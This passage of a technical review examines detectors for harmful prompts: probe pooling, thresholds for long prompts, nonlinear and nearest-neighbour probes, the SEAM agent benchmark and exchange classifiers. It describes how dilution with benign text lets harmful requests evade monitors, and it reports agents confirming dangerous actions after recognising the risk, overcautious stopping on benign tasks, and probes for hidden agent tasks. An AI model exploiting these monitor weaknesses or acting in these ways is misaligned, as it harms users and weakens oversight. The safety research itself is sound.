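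To bring the false positive rate for million-token prompts down to 1%, q would have to fall to about one in 100 million. How far the threshold must rise to achieve this depends on how common extreme scores are. If benign scores follow a bell curve, it needs to rise only from 4.75 to 5.61 standard deviations above the average. If extreme scores become ten times rarer with each additional point, it needs to rise by two points. A harmful passage that scores far above the original threshold would still exceed it after either increase, but one with a lower score might not.

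Independence is a poor assumption for real text because neighbouring tokens share a topic and often activate the same features. False alarms therefore tend to come in clusters. If they always came in groups of ten, a rate of one per million tokens would mean one group per ten million tokens, and the detector would flag only about 10% of million-token prompts. False alarms may also be concentrated in certain prompts. A repository of security tools might produce hundreds, while most other repositories produce none.

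The Gemini results allow a rough check of whether false alarms are independent. The maximum probe flagged 43.97% of long benign prompts and 1.88% of short ones, and the coding questions in the long prompts came from the same short test set. If false alarms were independent and the short prompts averaged 10,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, the probe would flag 82% of prompts with 900,000 tokens. A lower average would make the predicted rate even higher. The observed rate is about half of 82%, as one would expect if false alarms cluster.

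The check is only approximate because this probe has several heads. Each head scores the tokens differently and takes its own maximum, and the probe adds these maxima. Each maximum tends to rise with prompt length, so the sum may rise more when there are more heads. This could help explain why going from 10 to 20 heads in the probe trained with a maximum raised the false alarm rate on long benign prompts from 7.76% to 82.14%.

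Detectors that accumulate risk face a similar problem. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a detector that reads a model's response as it appears. It estimates a risk qᵢ at each token and combines the estimates as

R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

R can never fall as a response gets longer. At a constant risk of 0.0001 per token, it reaches 9.5% after 1,000 tokens and 50% after about 6,900. The detector learns its risk estimates from whole responses, so training can lower those estimates for safe text. But on one of the two test collections, most of its false positives were in the longest fifth of safe responses. The same was true of a competing detector, so the formula is probably not the only cause.

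### Thresholds from short prompts

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts by minimising a weighted average of its error rates, in which flagging an ordinary benign prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack. They then applied the same threshold to the long prompts.

As an attack prompt gains benign text, its mean token score falls towards the benign average, and a fixed threshold no longer catches it. The maximum score of a benign prompt can only rise or stay the same as tokens are added, and eventually it crosses the threshold. On long prompts, the mean therefore misses nearly all attacks and the maximum often raises false alarms partly because the threshold was set on short prompts.

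In an appendix, the researchers repeated the selection with false alarms on ordinary prompts counting 50 times as much as misses:

| Probe | Long attacks missed, original weighting | Long benign prompts flagged, original weighting | Long attacks missed, stricter weighting | Long benign prompts flagged, stricter weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
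| Trained with attention, tested with a maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.16% | 3.82% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 9.96% | 0.37% |

The 43.97% figure therefore reflects the combination of a maximum and a lenient threshold more than the maximum itself. With the stricter weighting, the same kind of probe flagged only 3.82% of long benign prompts and still caught nearly all the long attacks. On short prompts, however, it missed 24.13% of attacks instead of 8.35%. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted error, so the new weighting may also have changed which version they kept.

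A single threshold is therefore a compromise between prompt lengths, and an operator could use a higher one for longer prompts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags at any point, and sets the threshold to control that rate. This is the right rate to control when the maximum token score is used, because it reflects how the chance of a false alarm accumulates over the whole sequence. But the sequences used to set the threshold need to be about as long as those that will be monitored.

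Long prompts may also change the token scores themselves. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a detector that compares an input's activations with stored examples. The study standardised activations with statistics from short inputs, then measured the cosine similarity between the average activation for short negative examples and the average for new negative examples of different lengths. In Gemma-4-E4B, the similarity was 0.910 for short inputs, 0.063 for medium ones and 0.248 for long ones. This shift would affect a linear probe only if some of it lay along the probe's weights. In that case, the value of q measured on short prompts would be wrong for long ones, and no pooling rule alone could correct it.

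### Rewarding sustained evidence

False alarms from isolated words are a serious problem in biology and chemistry, where legitimate experts use the same terms as people seeking weapons. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a linear probe rely on longer stretches of text. They averaged token scores over windows of 16 tokens and trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest window averages.

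They also added a penalty for uneven window scores in benign exchanges. Each window receives a weight pₜ, which is the sigmoid of mₜ / 2, so high-scoring windows count more. If μ is the weighted average of the window scores, the penalty is their weighted variance:

V = (sum of pₜ(mₜ − μ)²) / (sum of pₜ)

Suppose a benign exchange has four windows with scores of −2, −2, −2 and 4. The penalty is about 9, and training multiplies it by 0.01 before adding it to the ordinary loss. Four windows that each score −0.5 have the same plain average but no penalty. The researchers left harmful exchanges out of the penalty because the evidence in them may legitimately be spread across several places, such as a harmful request and a later elaboration of it. When they applied the penalty to all exchanges, performance on the chemistry tests fell.

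At a false positive rate of 1%, the method raised the detection rate by 35.55% over a strong earlier probe that also used windows. It also raised log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lowest ones, by a reported 16.80%. That gain is the difference between scores of 65.35 and 82.15 on the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, so it is in percentage points, and the 35.55% seems to be as well. Top-K training alone accounted for 13.48 points of the AUROC gain, and the penalty added 3.32.

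The gains depended heavily on the benign examples. He and colleagues also tested their own version of the rolling-window attention probe from the Gemini study. With Llama and ordinary chat as the benign examples, it scored 93.41 and their new probe 96.00. When the benign examples were conversations about biology, the scores fell to 19.58 and 68.29. A probe that raises few false alarms on ordinary traffic can be almost useless for the experts whose requests most resemble harmful ones.

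On the chemistry tests, the new probe gained only 2.75 points over the earlier window probe with Llama, about the size of the variation between training runs. A more direct test of isolated words used 448 harmless prompts that each contained a term associated with biological weapons. The new probe improved ordinary AUROC by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, but another probe did better on both. The new probe still failed on some long technical conversations and on questions about a game that simulates epidemics. Requiring sustained evidence does not help there because the alarming vocabulary continues throughout, even though the content is benign.

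### The cost for short harmful passages

Top-K pooling can draw all eight of its top windows from a single harmful sentence in a mixed prompt, because the windows overlap. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a single token belongs to 16 windows. In the toy example, the benign prompt scores −0.25 under both the rolling-window and top-K rules, because averaging within the window, not the top-K step, suppresses a one-token spike. K would have to exceed 16 before the rule required any evidence beyond the windows containing one token, and performance was already worse at K = 16 than at K = 8.

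The gain from top-K training therefore cannot come from agreement between separate windows. It may come from how training spreads its corrections over the tokens around a peak.

The window imposes a minimum length on the harmful passage. Suppose harmful tokens score +6 and benign ones −2. A 16-token window containing L harmful tokens has an average of L/2 − 2, which is above zero once L reaches 5. As in the averaging model, more than a quarter of the tokens must be harmful, but only within the 16-token window. If the passage has nine tokens or fewer, at least eight windows contain all of it, so averaging the top eight windows gives the same result as using the highest one alone. For a 16-token passage, averaging lowers the result only from 6 to 5.

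He and colleagues use top-K pooling only in training. At run time, the probe updates a moving average at each token, giving the newest window a weight of 0.1 and the previous value a weight of 0.9. This adds some delay. In the same example, a five-token passage now peaks just below zero and a six-token passage peaks at 0.29. If harmful tokens score only +2, the moving average raises the minimum passage length from nine tokens to twelve. Twelve tokens is still only about one short sentence, so the rule should weaken detection only slightly when a mixed prompt contains a complete harmful request, and more when the only sign of harm is a brief phrase.

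The experiments did not vary the length of the harmful passage, so they do not measure this effect directly. The biology and chemistry exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens. On general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, the method's advantage over the earlier window probe shrank to between 0.3 and 1.1 points of log-space AUROC, and some simpler pooling rules did slightly better. He and colleagues suggest that the shorter context and looser definitions of harm contributed to this result. They also acknowledge that benign text could dilute the evidence their probe detects.

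A detector can also accumulate evidence without a fixed window. The classic method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds each new score to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. On the toy prompts, the total peaks at 12 for the harmful passage and at 5 for the alarming word. Benign text before or after the passage does not change the peak, although the threshold must still rise with prompt length to control false alarms.

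*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested a learned version of this method on false statements in generated text. At the same false alarm rate, the method needed 11 to 13 tokens to detect a false passage, compared with 31 for a linear detector that judged each token separately. Accumulating evidence can therefore make detection faster as well as more cautious, because many moderately suspicious tokens can trigger an alarm before any single token is suspicious enough. But these delays cover only the passages that the detector caught, and a five-token harmful phrase may be too short to provide enough evidence for an alarm.

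## Nonlinear probes and what they add

Taking the maximum of token scores is nonlinear, but each token's score still comes from a linear boundary. A probe can also use a curved boundary, and measuring what the curve adds requires comparing it with a linear boundary under the same pooling rule. It also matters whether the probe applies its nonlinear function before or after pooling the tokens.

### Curving the boundary after averaging

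Let z be the average activation over all the tokens of a prompt. An MLP probe is a small network that computes

s = v·max(0, Wz + c) + b

The matrix W turns z into several hidden values, the maximum replaces negative values with zero, and v weights what remains. A polynomial probe instead adds products of the entries of z to the linear score:

s = b + w·z + (sum over i and j of qᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ) + products of three or more entries

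Both can detect some composed harm that a linear probe must miss. In the earlier example, text about one of two ingredients is at (1, 0) or (0, 1) and an equal mixture is at (0.5, 0.5), so no linear rule can flag the mixture and pass both parts. The polynomial rule z₁z₂ − 0.1 > 0 can, because the product is 0.25 for the mixture and zero for either part. An MLP with three hidden values can compute

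max(0, z₁ + z₂) − max(0, z₁ − z₂) − max(0, z₂ − z₁) − 0.5

The first three terms equal twice the smaller entry, so the score is 0.5 for the mixture and −0.5 for either part.

Dilution weakens both signals, but it weakens the polynomial's faster. If the two ingredients make up a share p of the text and the rest contributes nothing, the mixture moves to (p/2, p/2). The MLP's signal falls from 1 to p, and the polynomial's falls from 0.25 to p²/4. At p = 0.1, the MLP's signal has dropped by 90% and the polynomial's by 99%. A product of three entries would drop by 99.9%. A polynomial probe on averaged activations may therefore detect composed harm in a short prompt, but its signal may fade faster than a linear one as benign text accumulates.

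### Why the order matters

Suppose one prompt has token scores of 6, −2, −2 and −2, and another has four scores of 0. Both average 0, so any function of the average gives them the same result. If the probe replaces negative scores with 0 before averaging, the averages become 1.5 and 0, and a threshold between them separates the prompts.

The same applies to activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* gives the formula for an MLP probe that works on each token before taking the mean:

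s = (MLP(h₁) + … + MLP(h_N)) / N

Such a probe can make ordinary tokens contribute almost nothing, so they add little noise to the average. In the earlier million-token prompt, 100 harmful tokens scoring +6 raised the plain mean by only 0.4 times its random variation. If the probe instead replaces each score s with max(0, s − 4) before averaging, each harmful token contributes 2 and about 99.9% of benign tokens contribute zero. The harmful tokens then raise the new mean by about seven times its random variation, assuming benign scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

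A cut at zero instead of 4 would give a ratio of only about 1.1, because 16% of benign tokens would still contribute. The probe therefore has to learn a high cut, but training on short prompts may not produce one, since a lower cut is enough for them. This may partly explain why the attention probe on Gemini missed most long attacks even though it passed every token through an MLP first.

Sparse autoencoders offer another nonlinear step before pooling. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes rewriting activations as autoencoder features, taking each feature's maximum over the tokens, and passing these maxima to a linear probe. If each ingredient has its own feature, a prompt that mentions both ingredients has maxima of (1, 1), however far apart the mentions are and however much benign text surrounds them.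 The linear rule f₁ + f₂ − 1.5 > 0 then detects the combination, but it would also flag a long chemistry textbook that mentions the two ingredients in unrelated chapters.

### Covariance probes

A covariance probe multiplies features within each token and then averages the products. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use the form

C = (1/N) × (sum over t of (Ahₜ)(Bhₜ)ᵀ)  
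s = (sum over i and j of WᵢⱼCᵢⱼ) + b

The learned matrices A and B reduce each activation to a few values, and each entry of C is the average product of two of these values. Although s is linear in C, it is nonlinear in the activations.

For example, a text with tokens at (1, 1) and (0, 0) has the same average, (0.5, 0.5), as one with tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the average product of the two entries is 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second. A covariance probe can therefore detect whether two features occur on the same token, which no probe on the average can. Because it multiplies before averaging, its signal also falls in proportion to p, not p².

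However, this form misses two ingredients on separate tokens unless attention has already brought them together. Subtracting the average activation first would help, because the average product would then be −0.25 for the second text and zero for a text that mentions only one ingredient. But this signal comes from the product of the two averages, so it again falls with p².

Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed covariance pooling for models of DNA, and Sarfati and colleagues used it to predict whether a language model's forecasts were correct. There is less reason to expect large gains on harmful text. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) compares how activations spread around their average for different categories of text. The difference in spread between hate speech and other text was a third as large as for the academic categories and was not consistent across models.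 However, the study compared the spread between texts, while a covariance probe measures the spread between tokens within one text.

### Nearest-neighbour detectors

A nearest-neighbour detector fits no boundary. It stores the activations of labelled examples, finds the k most similar to a new input, and scores the input by the share of them that are harmful:

s = (number of harmful examples among the k nearest) / k

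A probe that stores examples can recognise harmful prompts that form several separate groups with benign prompts between them. In the two-ingredient example, it would detect the mixture if it had stored enough harmful examples near (0.5, 0.5).

Many such detectors use cosine similarity, so the neighbours they find depend on the activation's direction, not its length. Benign text has its own features, which turn the activation towards the stored benign examples. If the harmful and benign parts have perpendicular activations of equal length, their average is closer to the benign part once p falls below 0.5. Storing diluted harmful examples could correct this, but the detector would need examples for many topics and harmful shares.

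### Linear and curved probes on the same averages

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They trained linear, MLP and polynomial probes on the same mean-pooled activations from four language models. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests that includes many disguised ones.

Their polynomial goes up to products of five entries. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 entries per activation, so a separate weight for every pair would already require nearly 29 million weights. They instead gave each degree k the form

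sum over r of λᵣ(uᵣ·z)ᵏ

with 64 learned vectors uᵣ per degree. This brings the whole probe to about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear one. They trained the linear part first, froze it, and then added one degree at a time.

The table shows F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
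| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. With 1,700 test prompts, sampling error in a single score is probably close to a point, though testing both probes on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. The choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice of probe. In Llama-3.2-3B, moving the linear probe from layer 16 to layer 12 raised its score from 83.18 to 84.62, slightly above the polynomial's score at layer 16. At layer 12, the polynomial led by only 0.16.

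The polynomial's gains were larger than average on some topics. For Gemma, it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on those about stereotypes and discrimination. It also did better on ToxicChat, a different collection of user requests, where it flagged 7.99% of acceptable requests, compared with the linear probe's 12.53%, and caught 82.24% of toxic ones, compared with 78.69%. Both error rates fell, so a shift in the threshold cannot be the only cause of the improvement. On another unfamiliar collection, from OpenAI, the two probes had similar false positive rates, 31.95% for the polynomial and 32.64% for the linear probe.

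Oldfield and colleagues did not vary how much of each prompt was harmful. Their probes apply the nonlinear step after averaging, so the results don't show whether applying one before averaging would preserve a rare signal.

They also propose a detector that saves compute by calculating the linear score first and adding higher-degree terms only when the result is uncertain. This could be risky for mixed prompts, because the linear probe may give a heavily diluted prompt a confidently benign score, and the detector would then never compute the terms that might have caught it. Suppose the detector stops when the estimated probability of harm is below 20%, which corresponds to a score of −1.39. In the earlier averaging example with 100 harmful tokens, the prompt reaches that score at about 1,200 benign tokens.

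### Curvature or a wider view

Gains are sometimes larger in other tasks. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that a model had reason to believe were false. They tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden second task. After each step, they appended a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, added a "yes" or "no" answer, and read the activations there.

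On Kimi K3, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 and MLP probes 0.94. Both used the same token and averaged scores over several layers, so this difference is good evidence for curvature in that model. A covariance probe and a small transformer both reached 0.98, but they also used more tokens and combined information across layers, which could explain the further gain. On the other larger models, all four types of probe were within 0.05 of one another.

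In a separate test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to detect when a hint had led a model to give an answer it did not believe. The covariance probe and the transformer consistently beat the linear and MLP probes. This again suggests that reading more tokens can matter more than using a nonlinear boundary. The task was to detect deception, so the results may not apply to detecting harmful requests.

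### Nearest neighbours across layers

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, built a nearest-neighbour detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads. An injection inside an ordinary document is one kind of mixed prompt. At each of a range of layers, the detector finds the share of malicious examples among the last input token's nearest neighbours, then averages these shares over the layers. It uses about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples.

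Results depended strongly on the language model that supplied the activations. The detector's overall F1 score was 0.87 with Phi-3.5, 0.84 with Gemma-3 and 0.52 with SmolVLM2. The detector missed 32% of text injections with Phi-3.5 and 25% with Gemma-3. Of the 140 image-based injections from one source, it caught all with Phi-3.5 and none with Gemma-3.

Thresholds did not transfer reliably either. Azov and colleagues chose them to keep the false positive rate at or below 0.1% on validation data, but on test data the rate rose to 6% for text with Gemma-3 and 11% for images with Phi-3.5. When they averaged over all the input tokens instead of reading the last one, the detector flagged over 80% of benign text inputs, so looking up neighbours evidently did not make up for poor pooling. The main comparison included no plain linear probe trained on the same examples, so it is unclear how much of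 the detector's performance came from using neighbours.

### A high AUROC with low precision

Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* (2026), used nearest neighbours to tell harmful answers from refusals in Llama-3.2-1B. The detector averages the activations of the first eight tokens of an answer and computes

score = (distance to refusals) − (distance to harmful answers)

where each distance is the average over the five nearest examples of that kind. Its AUROC was 0.960, but its AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) was only 0.587. AUPRC summarises how precise a detector's alarms are as it catches more of the positive cases.

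The gap arises because the test set contained only 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals, and precision depends on how common positive cases are, while AUROC does not. The reported accuracy of 0.883 and F1 score of 0.481 correspond to 13 harmful answers caught and 27 refusals wrongly flagged. The false positive rate was only 12%, but two-thirds of the flagged responses were refusals. Chance performance would give an AUPRC of about 0.06, so 0.587 is much better than guessing. With 14 positive cases, however, one more or one fewer error could change it considerably.

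The detector stored 526 refusals but only 33 harmful answers, which also affects the distances. Even if both kinds were equally spread out, the five nearest of 33 would usually be farther away than the five nearest of 526. On average, the harmful test answers were slightly closer to the stored refusals (2.911) than to the stored harmful answers (2.976). They could still rank above most refusals, because refusals were much closer to other refusals (1.326). Xu's detector can therefore rank answers well even though the obvious threshold of zero would miss many harmful ones.

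### Is refusal itself nonlinear?

If the model represented harmful and harmless prompts in a strongly curved arrangement, nonlinear probes should have a larger advantage. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is nonlinear. They compressed six small models' activations for harmful and harmless prompts with PCA, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, which are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

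They measured separation with the generalised discrimination value (GDV), which subtracts the average distance between classes from the average distance within them. It is 0 when the classes overlap completely and about −1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The best values were −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. Qwen2-1.5B reached −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP.

These figures are weak evidence that a linear boundary would fail, because GDV depends on how compact the clusters are as well as how far apart they are. If harmless prompts are spread evenly from −1 to 0 on a line and harmful ones from 0 to 1, a threshold at zero separates them perfectly, but the GDV is only −0.58. Squeezing each class into a single point changes the GDV to −1 without making the classes easier to separate. UMAP and t-SNE tend to produce compact clusters, and a two-dimensional PCA plot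 may leave out the direction that separates the prompts best.

Hildebrandt and colleagues did not train linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations, which would have tested the claim more directly. They also did not change the activations to test whether the model's refusals depended on the curved structure. Their smaller clusters may reflect topics within the prompt collections. Wollschläger and colleagues have stronger causal evidence that refusal involves several directions, but a single linear decision can still depend on several directions.

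### Data, training runs and the missing experiment

A more flexible probe can also fit accidental features of its training data. On WildGuardMix, the polynomial's advantage for Qwen was 1.85 points on prompts held out from the training set but only 0.04 on the separate test set. Oldfield and colleagues had nearly 87,000 labelled prompts, and they expect smaller datasets to require stronger measures against overfitting. The deception probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues were still improving at 153,000 examples. A classifier with a much smaller input needs less data. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a classifier that reads only how a probe's score changes during a model's reasoning improved little after a few thousand examples.

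More data of the same kind may not help if the probe learns wording instead of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that a neural network failed on the cleaned prompts about as badly as logistic regression.

Nonlinear probes also vary more between training runs, because they start from random weights and can reach different solutions. Kramár and colleagues found that keeping the best of 100 runs instead of the median run reduced the test loss by 0.008 on average and by a median of 0.003. Replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design reduced the loss from 0.064 to 0.025, but this changed the pooling as well as adding a neural network.

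None of these studies compared linear and nonlinear probes on mixed prompts with a controlled harmful share. The tests with long Gemini prompts come closest, but they hid requests in code and did not vary the harmful share in steps. A direct test would place the same harmful passages in increasing amounts of benign text and compare three mean-pooled probes: a linear one, one with an MLP after the mean, and one with an MLP before it. If only the third probe kept working as the benign share grew, averaging would be the main problem. If all three failed but a linear probe with a window rule succeeded, the token scores would contain the signal and the mean would be the wrong way to combine them. If every detector failed, the activations might no longer carry a usable signal.

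## Harm that appears only when parts are combined

Such an experiment would still use a hidden passage that is harmful by itself. Composed harm contains no such passage, so checking the input in pieces cannot detect the harm, and a linear detector that classifies every part as harmless must also classify their average as harmless. Something has to combine the parts before a detector is applied, and the language model itself is the obvious candidate.

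With SEAM, Zhou and colleagues test whether computer-use agents do this, under the condition that the instruction and every screen are harmless.

### Facts on different screens

SEAM contains 600 scenarios built from 150 rules. Each rule combines a fact about a person with a fact about an item or service, such as Mei Lin's pregnancy and the temperature of the hot tub. No page shows both facts. The agent reads a colleague's request in a webmail program, follows a link to a booking site, fills in a form and confirms. The shortest route takes 10 to 12 steps. A run counts as harmful if the site's log shows that the agent confirmed the dangerous option.

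To check that no single page revealed the harm, the researchers showed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash one page at a time and asked whether it was safe to proceed. When the model saw only the page about the person or only the page about the item, it gave the same answers on average in harmful and benign scenarios. When it saw all the pages together, it answered "stop" 88 to 92 percentage points more often in the harmful ones. The item's page alone did reveal some of the harm when the researchers removed the option of answering "unclear", producing a gap of 11 to 26 points, because some items are risky for some people.

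The table shows how often some of the agents took the harmful action. In the middle column, the pages were the same, but one sentence in the user's instruction stated both facts. The last column gives the share of benign twins the agents completed. In each twin, one changed fact makes the same action safe. "Thinking" means a written chain of thought.

| Agent | Harm only across screens | Harm stated by the user | Benign twins completed |
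|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high effort | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no thinking | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high effort | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K3, maximum effort | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

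The Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi agents completed nearly all the benign twins, so neither incompetence nor blanket refusal explains their results. They also mostly stopped when the user stated the danger, so they had the relevant safety knowledge.

The Claude and GPT agents did far less harm but also less of the benign work. Claude Opus 5.5 named a risk and stopped in 90.3% of the harmful runs, but also in 16.0% of the benign ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's harm rate of 0.2% at high effort is poor evidence of caution, because the agent failed to finish about 95% of the harmful tasks and 75% of the benign ones.

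### Inferring the harm and acting on it

An agent can fail because it never infers the harm, or because it infers the harm but continues the task. Agents rarely failed for lack of access to the facts. When the task led to the page with the fact about the person, the general-purpose agents in the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families opened that page in at least 99.3% of runs.

Zhou and colleagues showed several of the models the pages from their own tasks and asked whether to proceed. Without thinking, the models answered "stop" for 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks but also for 38% to 44% of the benign twins, so they were weak at inferring harm. With thinking, they answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of the twins.

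A correct answer didn't guarantee a safe action. At high effort, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered "stop" for 419 harmful tasks, but it had taken the harmful action in 200 of them. It had done so much more often when it answered "proceed", in 27 of 29 tasks.

An agent can recognize a danger more easily when asked about it than during a task, so the researchers also examined what the agents wrote before confirming. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not mention the fact about the person in 98.8% of its harmful runs. With thinking, it stated the conflict in at least 63% to 69% of them and then confirmed anyway. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives an action, and language models classified the text. Still, the results suggest that agents without thinking mostly fail to infer the harm, while many failures with thinking happen after the agent has inferred it.

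Some of the failures seem to occur because a relevant fact is no longer in the model's input. The researchers replayed runs up to the final page and asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash whether to submit. At high effort, it answered "stop" in 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on that page, but in only 9% to 14% when the fact was in an email it had read earlier. The agent receives the current screenshot and the previous two, along with its own visible replies but not its earlier reasoning. By the final page, the screenshot of the email would usually have been dropped. A probe on the activations at that point could not detect a harmful combination if one of the facts was missing from the input.

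Limited memory is only part of the explanation. Even when the fact was still on screen, the agent took the harmful action in 39.2% of runs at high effort and 62.7% without thinking. The weakness also extends beyond safety. When Zhou and colleagues replaced safety limits with budgets and similar limits, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke 92.6% of them at high effort and all of them without thinking. In the matching tasks with safety limits, it broke 52.6% at high effort and 82.3% without thinking.

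A general reminder to check earlier screens for danger lowered the harmful action rate by about 22 points, to 28.3% at high effort and 55.5% without thinking. A warning that stated the danger worked much better, but its effect depended on where it appeared. Across four configurations, agents took the harmful action in 7.4% to 58.3% of runs when the warning was in the colleague's email, and in 0.9% to 17.0% when the same sentence was in the user's instruction.

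### Aims that a model must infer

The user in SEAM means no harm. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied requests with harmful aims instead. They found that 15 frontier models generally refused more reliably when the aim was stated than when the models had to infer it from scattered text.

Difficulty piecing the parts together doesn't seem to explain the gap, since GPT-OSS-20B recovered harmless aims scattered through the text with 95% to 100% accuracy. More reasoning effort did help, raising GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe responses in 64,000-token inputs from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without the surrounding text, the share was 91% at medium effort and 92% at high.

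Fu and colleagues also classified GPT-OSS-20B's failures in inputs of 16,000 tokens:

| Reasoning effort | Safe response | Harm not recognised | Warned, then complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from recognising the harm, although the model also became less likely to warn the user and then comply. These figures somewhat overstate the model's safety, because a response counted as unsafe only if it received the highest score for fulfilling the harmful aim.

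Extra safety training had a clearer downside. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a method called SafePATH raised its rate of safe responses to the inferred aims from 34.2% to 82.3%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 41.2%.

### Judging the answer together with the request

A separate detector can help when the model fails to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system with two detectors, one for the input and one for the output. Both were language models trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

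Harm that appears only when a question and its answer are combined can get past both the input classifier and the output classifier. Suppose a user asks whether a client who is 22 weeks pregnant can use the spa's hottest tub, and the model answers, "Yes, an hour at 40 °C is fine." The question is harmless, and the answer would be harmless for many other clients, but it is dangerous for this one because she is pregnant.

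*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two detectors with an exchange classifier. It checks the input first, then checks the output together with the input, in batches, as the model writes.

The answer can also make the input easier to judge. When a request's meaning is spread over many places, the model has to combine the relevant parts to respond, and its answer may state what the input left implicit. Chua and colleagues found something similar in Llama's activations. Some attacks suppressed the harm signal in the prompt, but it returned during the reply.

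To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if red-teamers could use it to get answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, or 0.01871 per thousand queries, and two in 226,000 queries to the system with the exchange classifier, or 0.00885 per thousand.

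That is less than half the rate, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both systems had the same true rate, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this mattered little. The case for judging both sides together therefore depends on the reasoning as well as on these counts.

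### A loss for answers that turn harmful partway

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two separate ones. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. Let ψₜ be the activations of token t from all layers, joined into one long vector. The probe scores each token and averages the latest 16 scores:

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b  
mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

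The windows are the same length as those in He and colleagues' top-K probe.

Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to make a prediction at every token. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, the opening is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. A loss that weights all positions equally pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the opening, though nothing harmful has happened yet.

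The researchers instead weighted each position by its score:

L = sum over t of αₜ·ℓ(y, mₜ)  
αₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / (sum over s of exp(mₛ/τ))

Here y is the label, ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

For example, suppose a harmful exchange has three windows with scores of −4, −4 and 3, and only the last contains the harm. An equal average of the penalties would be about 2.7, mostly because of the two early windows. The weighted loss is only 0.06, because the last window receives 99.8% of the weight. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the last window would be a false alarm, and the weighted loss would be 3.0, compared with 1.0 for an equal average.

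This suits harm that appears only when parts are combined, because the probe can give each part a low score without penalty, as long as its score rises once the model has combined them.

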